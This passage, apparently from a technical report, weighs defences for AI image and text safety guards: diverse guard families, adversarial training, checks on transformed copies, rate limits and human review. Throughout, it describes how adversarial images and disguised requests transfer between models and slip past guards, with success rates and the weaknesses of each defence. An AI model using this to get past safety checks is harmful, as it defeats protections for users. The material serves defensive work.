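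**Using a guard from a different model family** should reduce shared mistakes, but guards from different companies can belong to the same family. Google's ShieldGemma 2 and NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guard, for example, both start from Gemma 3. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews the evidence on AI-written software, warns that models from different vendors often share training data and base models. Separate families don't guarantee independence either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that misleading text can transfer between vision-language models even where altered images do not, with signs of stronger transfer when the models share a language model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered images can now transfer between models too. When two guards are equally accurate,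 the one from a different family is still the better choice. Using it to replace an existing guard adds little overhead, while running it as a second guard adds computation and false alarms.

**Training on altered images** can make a guard harder to fool but less accurate on other images. Adversarial training adds images built to fool the model, with their correct labels, to the training data. *GARD* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, found that the conventional form of this training substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), vision-language models with some adversarially trained image encoders were much worse at describing pictures with blur, noise or fog, with drops of more than 50%. An operator could therefore strengthen a guard against rare, skilled attacks while weakening it against everyday edits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized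 Defenses* (2026) also found that models hardened by similar methods can share weaknesses, so their protection may be less varied than it seems.

Training on harmful requests that use known tricks has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning raised two models' scores for catching such requests by 21 and 48 points out of 100, but also caused the extra false alarms on blank inputs and suspicious wording. Training on ordinary edited copies takes fewer resources than adversarial training and targets the failures found in the commercial audit. The builder should reserve some edits for testing only, to check that the guard has learned more than a list of edits.

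**Checking transformed copies** may help because resizing, smoothing or rewriting the input can stop a carefully built change from working. The evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested a text defence that rewords the request several times and takes a majority vote. It cut harmful answers from 57% and 60% to 2% for one type of disguised request, but only from 39% to 30% and from 51% to 47% for the other.

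For images, *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* tested CIDER, which compares an image with a cleaned-up copy, and MirrorCheck, which compares it with a reconstruction. On MM-SafetyBench, they reduced the success rates of the three cross-modal attacks from 87–96% to 22–25%. CIDER took 8.5 seconds per input and MirrorCheck took 4.5. On a set of low-quality photographs, they lowered the guarded model's accuracy from 56% to 35% and 38%, respectively, which is a large loss for users who can't take better pictures. Running an ordinary guard on the original and two simple copies would take less computation than either method, though it requires three passes instead of one. If the guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless images on each pass, blocking an image when any of the three is flagged would wrongly block between 2% and 6% of harmless images.

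**Rate limits** work against attackers who need many attempts. If each edited copy has a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 14% chance in 3. The operator can use perceptual hashes to count similar uploads together, and can return a fixed refusal instead of a score, because a score would show the attacker whether each edit was helping. The limit should count only blocked attempts, so that it doesn't slow down people who upload many harmless photographs. It does little against someone who has downloaded the guard and prepared the image in advance, or who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

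**Human review** can catch patterns that don't show up in a single verdict, such as one account submitting ten versions of the same blocked picture. OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers to find people who misuse its image tools for biological harm, and suspends some accounts after repeated misuse. Reviewing every uncertain image is usually too expensive. If the guard gives different verdicts on the original and edited copies of 3% of images, a service with a million uploads a day would have 30,000 images to review each day. The operator can reserve reviewers for the most serious categories and for accounts with repeated blocks, and add the altered images they find to the next test set.
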